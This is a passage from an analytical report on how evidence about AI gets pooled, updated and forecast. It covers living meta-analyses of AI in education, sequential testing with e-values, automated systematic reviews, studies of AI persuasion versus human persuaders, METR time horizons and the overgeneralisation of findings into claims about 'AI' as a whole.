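Version 3 was the first to test moderators. It tested nine, and Version 6 tested 13. The team measures the evidence for each moderator with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if the moderator matters than if it doesn't. The team considers the evidence too weak to interpret when the Bayes factor is between 1/3 and 3.

The clearest result is that AI had a larger effect when it was added to normal teaching than when it replaced the teacher. In Version 3, the average effects were 0.65 and 0.16 respectively, with a Bayes factor of 8.7. In Version 6, the gap was 0.58 and the evidence was stronger. This result is plausible, but students who get AI on top of normal teaching may also get more teaching, a fault that Lawson and colleagues found in many ChatGPT studies. In Version 6, the Freiburg team also found larger effects when students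 spent more total time in the sessions, which is consistent with extra teaching explaining some of the difference.

Such findings can change substantially between versions, as the results for educational level show. In Version 3, the Bayes factor was 0.36, slight evidence against any difference between levels, and the estimate for primary schools was lower than the one for secondary schools. The Bayes factor was 5.1 in Version 5 and 9.9 in Version 6, both favoring a difference, with the largest effects in primary schools.

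The important moderator for this report's question is the year of the technology. In Version 3, the estimated gain was 0.02 per year (−0.14 to 0.19), and the Bayes factor for an effect of year was 0.9. In Version 6, the Bayes factor was about 1.7. If the year was equally likely to matter or not beforehand, a Bayes factor of 1.7 raises the probability that it matters from 50% to about 63%, so the review can't yet show whether newer AI helps students more.

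The study results in Version 6 make it easy to see why. The simple averages below leave out one study that covered both primary and secondary schools:

| Year of the technology | Primary schools | All other students | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | 0.80 (6 studies) | 0.33 (21 studies) | 0.43 |
| 2025–2026 | 1.22 (5 studies) | 0.64 (4 studies) | 0.96 |

The overall effect in the last column more than doubled, partly because more than half of the newer studies took place in primary schools, where effects were larger all along. The overall gain is 0.53, but the gains within the two groups of students are 0.42 and 0.31. Each of these is only about one standard error from zero, so a real improvement is quite possible, but there may have been none.

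### Priors and missing studies

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which effects are plausible before seeing the data. In Version 3, the prior for the average effect was a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, which is so wide that it pulled the estimate towards zero by only about 2%. When the team tried other priors, the average stayed between 0.38 and 0.41. Version 6 introduced revised priors along with the new moderators. This is another change in method that readers have to distinguish from new evidence, although with 37 studies any reasonable prior should make little difference.

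The team also checks for publication bias with RoBMA, which averages over many statistical models. The Bayes factor for bias was 0.29 in Version 3 and 0.36 in Version 6, which leaves about a 27% probability of bias. The corrected effect of 0.50 is almost the same as the uncorrected one.

This reassuring result is open to doubt, and the average of 0.52 could easily be too high. The five studies with more than 200 participants include over half of all the students, and their effects average 0.20, compared with 0.62 for the other 32 studies. This pattern depends on the cutoff, since the next-largest study, with 195 participants, found an effect of 1.25. It may also have causes other than publication bias, because three of the five large studies tested AI as a stand-alone tool, which seems to work less well. Still, the team itself cites a review by Boolzen and colleagues of generative AI across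 science, technology, engineering and mathematics, in which correcting for publication bias left an effect of only 0.076.

### Looking at the data again and again

Testing for significance at every update raises the chance of a false positive. With the usual 5% threshold, a single test of an effect that is actually zero gives a false positive 5% of the time. If a team repeats the test each time the same amount of new data arrives, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten. The chance after five tests is lower than the 23% expected from independent tests because successive updates share most of their data, so their results tend to agree. As the number of updates grows without limit, the chance approaches 100%, because random variation in the running average eventually carries it past the threshold.

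*LLAMA LIMA* has analyzed its data six times in its first year. Its current estimate is about five standard errors from zero, far more than chance would produce in six analyses. Repeated analysis is a more serious problem for a review whose result is close to the threshold for statistical significance, as it is in many comparisons of AI with people.

*Trial sequential analysis* comes from clinical trials, where organisers look at results before the trial ends. The reviewer first calculates how many participants a conclusive meta-analysis would need:

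N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² × 1/(1 − D²)

Here δ is the smallest effect worth finding, 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% test with 80% power, and D² is the share of the average's variance that comes from differences between studies. For a δ of 0.2 and a D² of 0.75, N is about 3,100. The reviewer then spreads the permitted 5% of false positives over the updates. A common rule allows

α(t) = 2 × (1 − Φ(1.96/√t))

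by the time the review has a fraction t of the participants it needs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Halfway there, the rule allows only 0.6%, so a first look at that point has to find an average at least 2.77 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96.

The weak point is N, because the reviewer has to choose δ in advance and estimate D² from the studies, and that estimate is poor when there are few studies. If D² turned out to be 0.90, the review would need about 7,800 participants. The method also assumes that researchers decide whether to run another study without regard to earlier results, but in practice an exciting first result often prompts more studies.

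*E-values* avoid both problems. An e-value is a number that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. It works like a bet at fair odds against the claim that AI makes no difference. A gambler who starts with one pound and bets on every study can't expect to make money if the claim is true. For a study with result g(i), one suitable bet is

e(i) = exp(δ × g(i)/SE(i)² − δ²/(2 × SE(i)²))

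which is the likelihood of the result if the effect is δ, divided by its likelihood if the effect is zero. The reviewer multiplies the e-values of successive studies to get a running total E. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, then gives the guarantee:

P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if there is no effect

With α at 5%, the reviewer can keep checking E after every study indefinitely, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The guarantee holds even if earlier results influence whether anyone runs another study.

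*Bayesian updating* multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each new result. The answer depends only on the data so far and not on how often anyone looked. Here are all three calculations for four invented studies with a standard error of 0.15 each. The e-value bets on a δ of 0.3, and the prior is a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3:

| Newest result | Average so far | Ordinary p-value | Running e-value | Bayesian 95% interval |
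|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.046 | 7.4 | −0.02 to 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.059 | 3.8 | −0.02 to 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.012 | 14 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 28 | 0.06 to 0.34 |

The ordinary test is significant after the first study, not significant after the second, and significant again after the third. The e-value passes 20 only after the fourth, because a test that lets reviewers look at the results at any time requires stronger evidence.

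A Bayesian model only partly solves the problem of repeated updates inflating the error rates of conventional tests, which was one reason the Freiburg team chose it. If the prior is accurate, 95% of the intervals contain the true effect however often the team looks. But with a prior as wide as the one in Version 3, the interval is almost the same as an ordinary confidence interval, so if the true effect were zero, it would also exclude zero at least once in five looks about 14% of the time. A Bayes factor against an effect of exactly zero does better in simple cases because it is an e-value, so the threshold of 20 applies to it too.

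None of these methods accounts for selective publication. If journals published only significant positive results, each study in the example would have an e-value of at least 6.8, and two false positives would push the combined e-value past 20. Some reviewers also question whether reviews need sequential corrections. Cochrane advises against basing a review's main conclusions on sequential methods, because reviewers don't control when studies arrive and their readers make different decisions with different stakes. That advice is reasonable for a review that reports an estimate and its interval, but a review that announces "AI now significantly outperforms experts" as soon as the result reaches significance does need a correction.

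### A valid test of an outdated average

Even a perfect correction protects only against chance. For example, ten studies of an old AI model might each find a result of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.15. The developer might then replace the model with one that has no effect, and 15 studies of the new model might all find exactly zero.

The average effect over the 25 studies is 0.16, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.22. The running e-value, again computed with a bet on an effect of 0.3, is still about 28. A Bayesian analysis with the same prior would also put the effect clearly above zero. Each method correctly rejects the claim that AI had no effect in any of these studies, but a school that buys the current model gets no benefit from it.

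With e-values, reviewers can test the accumulating data as often as they like without inflating the false positive rate, but e-values don't correct for outdated data. Likewise, a confidence interval that stays valid under continuous monitoring estimates only the average of the effects studied so far.

Updating a review moves its average toward the current effect, but slowly. *LLAMA LIMA* has grown by between four and five studies per version. If a review had 34 studies with an effect of 0.40, and every new study found 0.80, five new studies would raise a simple average to 0.45. After a year and 30 new studies, the average would be 0.59, about halfway to the current effect. A living review of AI therefore needs a method that accounts for drift, such as a regression on model version, as well as an update schedule.

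### Handing the work to AI

Updating every two months is a lot of work. For Version 2 of *LLAMA LIMA*, the team screened 175 new records to find six studies, and two people coded each study independently. AI could greatly reduce this work, and several teams have tested how well it does.

Cao and colleagues (2025) built otto-SR, a system that screens papers and extracts data with OpenAI's models. In their tests it found 96.7% of the eligible papers, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers, and it extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7%. It then repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work that the team estimates would take people about 12 years. It found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed. The updated result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

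In *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents run an entire meta-analysis from a single question, including the search, the effect sizes and the final report. The question was whether messages written by language models persuade people better than other messages. The researchers compared the output with a meta-analysis by human experts.

The system included five of the experts' seven studies. Its search missed one, and it couldn't get the full text of the other. It also added three studies. One was newer than the experts' search and one was a preprint outside their sources, so both were reasonable additions. The third measured which messages people preferred, which is a different question from the review's.

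The system's pooled effect was 0.143 in favour of language models, with a confidence interval from 0.059 to 0.226. The experts' estimate was 0.020, which lies outside that interval. Taherinezhad and colleagues call this strong agreement because the two differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance used in an earlier project on reanalyses. But 0.20 is the conventional size of a small effect, and most effects in this field are smaller. Readers would conclude from the experts' review that language models and people are about equally persuasive, but from the automated one that language models are better.

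Part of the gap may come from the question, which required the system to compare language models with "non-LLM or human-authored control messages". These could include messages that weren't meant to persuade anyone, which are much easier to outperform than messages from human persuaders. The system's estimate may be fair for this looser comparison. An automated review can merge different baselines as easily as a human review can, and do it faster.

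Errors in extraction are harder to spot. Jansen and colleagues (2025) had eight language models extract hundreds of thousands of data points from thousands of studies. In total, the models took less than an hour to do work that would take a person more than 6,500 hours. However, in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, Macnamara (2026) points out that the models' accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable and was consistently below that of the human coders, assuming the human coders were right.

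The models also had trouble judging the quality of studies. Macnamara cites a test by Xia and colleagues in which three models judged 92% to 93% of cases correctly on their best criteria, but only 67% to 70% on their worst, which was whether the groups had received the same treatment apart from the thing under study. Unequal treatment of this kind spoils many experiments on AI in education. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones are probably more accurate, but they may not have improved equally on every criterion.

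Macnamara is more worried about the people who check the output. They may trust the AI over their own reading, stop checking carefully, or believe they have considered everything about a study when the AI read only the main PDF, not the supplement or data files. Jansen and colleagues suggest saving time by calling in a second person only when the first coder and most of the models disagree. This works if the coder's errors and the models' errors are independent. If the coder and the AI are each wrong 5% of the time, both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases. But if the coder keeps adjusting the prompts until the AI agrees, the AI may repeat the coder's mistakes. If it repeats half of them, 2.5% of the entries will be wrong without anyone noticing.

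Macnamara proposes an experiment that randomly assigns skilled reviewers to work without AI or with AI in different roles. Until someone runs it, a reasonable compromise is to let AI search and screen at every update, since a wrongly included paper is easy to remove later, and to have two people independently check every number that enters the average. With five new studies every two months, that isn't much work.

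### The delay that updating cannot remove

Faster reviewing shortens only the last part of the delay between a model's release and the evidence reaching readers. The November 2025 meta-analysis came out a year after its literature search, while Version 2 of *LLAMA LIMA* came out about one month after its search. That is a real gain, but most of the evaluation lag builds up before researchers submit their papers.

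Of the 37 studies in Version 6, 28 used technology from 2024 or earlier. Even among the 15 studies published in 2026, only one used technology from that year, while seven used technology from 2025, six from 2024 and one from 2023. The study of 2026 technology, by Wang and Kuo, had 83 participants and concerned pupils with dyslexia who were learning to solve arithmetic word problems. It found a large effect of 1.28. A secondary school can't learn from that study what this year's models would do for its algebra classes, and searching every week instead of every two months would not find another study of 2026 technology.

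For tests in which an AI system answers fixed questions, the reviewers could fill the gap themselves by running each new model on the same questions. But a classroom experiment needs new students and often a whole term. The most useful addition to a living review's regular updates may therefore be a list of the current models and kinds of students for which it has no studies. Researchers and funders could use the list to decide which experiments to plan for the next term.

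## From pooled results to capability forecasts

Even a living review that lists all its gaps covers only models that researchers have already tested. A hospital signing a three-year contract, or a ministry planning teacher numbers, needs some idea of what later models will do. To forecast this, analysts can extend the trend in pooled results, or test each new model on a common set of tasks and track the scores.

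### One more step on the line

In the six invented studies of AI and experts, the regression line rose by 0.45 per generation. One more step takes it from 0.58 to 1.03, where the average AI answer would beat about 85% of expert answers. The standard error of the line at generation x is

SE(x) = 0.15 × √(1/6 + (x − 1)²/4)

Here 1 is the average generation in the data and 4 is the sum of the squared distances from it. The error grows with distance from the middle of the data, from 0.10 for the newest tested generation to 0.16 for the next one. This assumes a straight line and no other differences between studies. The forecast is much less certain if either assumption is wrong:

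| Assumption | Forecast for the fourth generation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, no other differences between studies | 1.03 | 0.72 to 1.35 |
| Straight line, other differences with a τ of 0.28 | 1.03 | 0.2 to 1.9 |
| Random walk | 0.57 | −0.3 to 1.4 |

The six studies are compatible with all three rows. Twenty more studies of the same model generations would narrow the first interval, but the forecaster would still have to guess the third step from only two.

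Scores also have ceilings. In the biomedical exam questions that Cheverko and colleagues pooled, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 81.9% to 90.1%, an average of 15.4 points per step, and another step of that size would give an impossible 105.5%. Adding the average step on the log-odds scale instead gives 95.8%, which is possible. But if 5% of the answers in the official key are wrong, even a perfect model will score about 95%.

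Researchers usually respond to a ceiling by writing a harder test, which can distort the trend in the other direction. Suppose a new model would lead experts by 1.0 on the old test but only ties them on the new one. A regression that treats both tests as the same task would show AI's lead falling from 0.58 to zero.

### Old successes and old failures

Successes and failures of old models are not equally useful for forecasting. For a fixed set of tasks, let

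B(t) = the highest success rate among all models available at time t

If developers only added new models, B could never fall, because people could keep using the old ones. An old model's success is therefore usually a lower bound on what later models can do, but its failure is not an upper bound. For example, GPT-4o solved a third of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, and GPT-5 later solved three quarters.

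A model's failure on a test may not even set an upper bound on what that model can do. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, showing that models often fail a bare question but succeed with better tools and instructions. To show how small handicaps could compound, they suppose that a test setup falls short in nine independent ways. If each shortfall leaves the model with 95% of its ability, the model keeps 63% overall. At 90% each, it keeps 39%. They acknowledge that real handicaps overlap and can offset each other, so these figures are only an illustration.

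The lower bound has exceptions too. The old model may have succeeded because it had seen the test. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies that used ChatGPT, in which Balloccu and colleagues found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark items to the models within a year. A later model may well succeed on the same items again and still fail on new ones.

Updates can also make a product worse, as happened to Perplexity's answers on infertility. If the developer has retired the earlier version, users can't go back to it. A model can also pass a test and fail at the job the test was meant to represent, for example because real patients leave out details that written cases include.

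Past failures are still some evidence about what later models can do. If five successive models fail a task while their scores on similar tasks keep rising, the sixth is less likely to succeed than if only one model had tried and failed. But this inference depends on the trend across models, which a single pooled average doesn't show.

### Persuasion: from no difference to a clear lead

Research on persuasion shows how quickly a pooled result can mislead when used as a forecast. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 12 effect sizes from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between language models and people of 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Taherinezhad and colleagues later tried to reproduce this expert review with AI agents.

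Egger's test found a small-study effect (p = 0.018), while trim-and-fill added no studies. Hölbling and colleagues conclude from the trim-and-fill result that the risk of publication bias is low, but this method often misses such bias. I² was 76%. τ, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.11, so the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between about −0.23 and 0.27.

The review appeared in December 2025, and its search ended that May. By December, another team was already collecting new data. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI system or a person, without being told which. The shifts below are in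 points on that scale, compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic:

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

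All five leads were statistically significant. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Improved models could explain the change from "no difference" to a clear lead. The review covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the later experiments included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in the first three experiments, which suggests that the choice of model matters. However, the later experiments also included ChatGPT-4o, which is older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

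There is stronger evidence that the design matters. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, although accurate claims were not noticeably more persuasive than inaccurate ones.

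In most of the review's comparisons, AI had no chance to use this advantage, because participants read a single message. Going by the review's table of studies, the 12 results break down like this:

| Model | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 3 |

In the review, newer models mostly held conversations and older ones wrote single messages, so it is hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the format. Hölbling and colleagues tried to do so with a regression on model, format and topic, which explained 82% of the heterogeneity. In that regression, conversations were 0.49 more effective than single messages, and GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were *more* persuasive than GPT-4, by 0.22.

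Neither estimate means much. The regression has six coefficients for seven studies, each with its own combination of model, format and topic, so it can reproduce most of the studies' averages exactly. GPT-3's apparent advantage is the difference between one study of vaccination messages and another of health stories. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the regression may be overfitted.

A change in format can't be the whole explanation either. For Claude's political conversations, the same regression gives an effect of about zero. The slowed-down AI in the later experiments also still shifted opinions by about five points more than the random workers had, although the two were in different experiments. Better models or better instructions could explain that difference. The researchers had told the AI to use the strategy that worked best in earlier research.

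The two results also conflict less than they seem to. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, AI's leads would be between 0.16 and 0.33 standard deviations. Most of that range lies inside the review's prediction interval. A reader who looked at that interval in December 2025 would have been less surprised in June 2026 than one who remembered only "no difference".

Researchers could separate the explanations by randomly assigning people to an old or a new model, with or without a length limit, and giving all the models the same instructions.

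### Linking benchmarks on one scale

Direct measurement avoids some of these problems because the same organisation tests each new model in much the same way. But no single test stays useful for long, because old models score near zero on hard tests and new ones score near 100% on easy tests. Analysts therefore need a way to link scores from different tests.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, does this with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In its basic form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

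score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(b) × (C(m) − D(b))))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. Model A scores 73% on the easy benchmark and hasn't taken the hard one. Model B scores 95% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Model C has taken only the hard one and scores 73%. In log odds, Model B is 1.9 above Model A on the easy benchmark, and Model C is 2.0 above Model B on the hard one. Model C is therefore about 3.9 above Model A, although the two never took the same benchmark.

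The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes it by convention. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, Epoch AI sets GPT-5 at 150, and the index uses data from about 165 models.

The links depend on models like B. If few models have been tested on both benchmarks, or if B was trained on the easy questions, every comparison across the link will be inaccurate. Developers can cause further errors by choosing which scores to publish. The index also reduces each model to one number, so it can't show that a model is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at judging research ideas. A ten-point gain on the index has no direct meaning for a hospital or a school.

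Pooled results are useful in forecasting mainly because they show whether progress is speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, which ran the developer trials. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. On that estimate, a forecaster who extended the earlier trend from October 2025 would have predicted about half of the later gain.

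Outsiders can't fully check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions.

### Time horizons

METR's own measure, the time horizon, has units that people can understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals complete software, machine learning and security tasks while METR times them. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each system, METR fits a curve

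log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p is one half, or 2^(α/β).

METR initially estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. These two points imply a β of about 0.56, and the resulting curve predicts success on about 26% of tasks that take a person eight hours. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 worked on them. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

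The measured horizon has grown exponentially, and its doubling time has shortened. The first three doubling times below come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (August 2025). The fourth comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news article by Faisal (2026) on METR's latest update.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
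|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the measurements to much longer tasks. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR had warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The human times for the new, longer tasks are partly estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a task just to be timed.

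The growth rate of METR's time horizons is much more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's testers were systematically fast or slow by as much as people typically differ from each other, all the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

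The reason is simple. If every human time is too long by the same factor c, then

log₂(c × horizon) = log₂(c) + log₂(horizon)

If the bias is the same for all tasks, the whole line moves up and its slope stays the same. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by only about four months. But a bias that differs between short and long tasks would change the slope. For example, if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the estimated growth rate could be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

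The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed (METR, 2026). In a later note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that counting no task as longer than eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

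Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. They reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, replacing METR's straight line between task length and difficulty for AI with a flexible curve. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but it rose steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

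Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their finding may make the recent speed-up more impressive, since the latest doublings came faster even though each probably required more improvement than those in the flat region. But it also means forecasters can't assume that every doubling requires the same amount of improvement. Nobody knows whether the curve stays steep or flattens again beyond the longest tasks tested.

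### Measuring AI against forecasters

Neither measure is protected against leaked answers, and neither continually updates its human baseline. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. AI systems and people give probabilities for questions such as whether a price will rise by a certain date. When the answer is known, each forecast gets a Brier score:

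score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The human forecasters include members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. For a fair comparison, AI and people have to answer the same questions, just as AI and radiologists have to read the same scans. If they answer questions from different rounds, the benchmark has to adjust their scores using estimates of how hard each question was, which adds another source of error.

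ForecastBench researchers have to wait for events before they can score forecasts, so a new model's score arrives late and is at first based on short-term questions. A model that can see a prediction market's current price may also do well by repeating it. Repeating the price would be sensible forecasting, but it wouldn't show that the model could replace the people who set it.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

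A time horizon of a working week doesn't mean that AI can do an employee's job for a week. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while employees draw on earlier conversations and knowledge of their organisation. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers with little background on the project. It also found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests graded it.

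The latest update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. By the one-sided rule above, these failures don't set an upper bound on what next year's models can do, but they do show that the horizon on checkable tasks doesn't apply to every kind of work today.

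In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap by comparing horizons predicted from ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-work horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would be about a year and a half behind the predicted ones. Naam argues that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the predicted horizons, in which case the delay is getting longer.

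The size of the gap is uncertain. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations from the ECI, and the companies may define success differently from METR. Employees also choose which tasks to give to AI, so the internal horizon will be too short if they mainly give AI the work that is hardest to specify, and too long if they keep that work for themselves. Still, a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss, and it is in the same direction as METR's finding about messy tasks.

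### How earlier forecasts turned out

A forecast made in August 2025 from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would have put the best horizon in November 2026 at about 11 hours using the historical doubling time of 210 days, or about 25 hours using the 2025 doubling time of 135 days. Both would have been too low, since the reported horizon was a working week, or about 40 hours. But METR later raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, and starting from the revised estimate, the 2025 doubling time gives almost exactly 40 hours. The forecast using that doubling time was therefore too low mainly because the first measurement was too low. The match is partly luck, though, because METR has changed the tasks again.

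Some forecasts of faster progress failed over the same period. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, more than three times GPT-5's result. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that AI would soon speed up AI research. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one commenter noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on the software repair test by the end of August. The best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, so the models had made about half of the predicted gain.

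By November 2026, the scenario looked too cautious on a different measure. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. In the same month, Naam calculated that the scenario's task horizons were more than 100 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. Both comparisons could be right, because AI research may be speeding up as the scenario predicted while employees still can't hand over long, messy tasks. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by naming one measure, one set of tasks and one date in advance, and by stating what they will do if the testers revise the scale.

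## What policy claims the evidence can support

A forecast that names one measure and one date is easy to check. Published studies' conclusions are often vaguer because they don't name the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their audit (47.3% to 57.9%) make a class-level claim, meaning they generalize from tests of particular models to "AI" or "language models" as a whole.

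Gringras and Salahshoor had a language model label 18,565 abstracts, and it marked about 42% as class-level. Judged against human coders, it found about 75% of the class-level claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other abstracts. A simple correction for these errors is

true share = (marked share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which gives (0.42 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.95 − 1), or 53%. The team's more detailed correction gives 52.5%. If they had relied on only one of their two coders, the figure would have been 50.2% or 58.6%, so "about half" is as precise as the evidence allows. The share seems to be rising. In the sample that people also labelled, it was 42% for papers from 2022 to 2024 and 60% for later ones.

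Some of these claims are justified. A team that tests the best models from five developers and finds that they all fail has some basis for writing about language models in general. A team that tests one cheap model has very little, but the audit counts both teams' claims as class-level.

Even the full text of a paper often omits how the researchers ran the model. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering, and this can change their scores considerably. Of 524 full-text papers on such models, only 111 (21.2%) disclosed whether reasoning was on. Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools disclosed whether the model had access to any.

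### From one test to "AI cannot"

An invented finding shows how a conclusion can widen as people repeat it:

| Where it appears | Wording | What this version leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and results | In September 2024, GPT-4o mini, without tools or worked examples, diagnosed 52 of 100 written cases correctly. Doctors diagnosed 70. | |
| Abstract, results | GPT-4o mini diagnosed fewer cases correctly than doctors. | The date, the settings and the size of the gap |
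| Abstract, conclusion | Large language models are worse than doctors at diagnosis. | The model |
| Later review | Large language models are not reliable at diagnosis. | The comparison with doctors |
| Policy brief | AI cannot diagnose patients. | That the model was right in more than half of the cases |

Each writer changes only a few words, but the last sentence isn't true even of the model in the study. Positive findings can become overly broad in the same way, from "this model beat these trainees on these cases" to "AI outperforms doctors". Gringras and Salahshoor describe how claims can change similarly between a study and a headline, but they didn't trace real citations, so it is unclear how often a claim goes through all of these changes.

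Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reports on a study in which Oxford University researchers had people seek health advice from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The article summarises the result as "AI often gave wrong health advice". It also reports journalist Kevin Roose's objection that the study covered only these three models. OpenAI had since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. But according to the article, most of the wrong advice came from how people asked their questions. People may still leave out important symptoms when they ask a newer model, even if it knows more medicine.

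### How fast claims age

One study can therefore contain claims that go out of date at different speeds. Iacono proposes sorting claims into four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Examples | How fast it is likely to age | What researchers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Accuracy, "AI can't do this" | Fast, after a major new model | Date the claim and retest some cases |
| Behaviour of a deployed product | Refusals, speed, cost | Fast, after any change to the product | Report the whole setup and name the changes that would require a new test |
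| Error patterns and mechanisms | Typical mistakes, effects of prompts | Varies, since a pattern can outlast a score | Retest typical failures |
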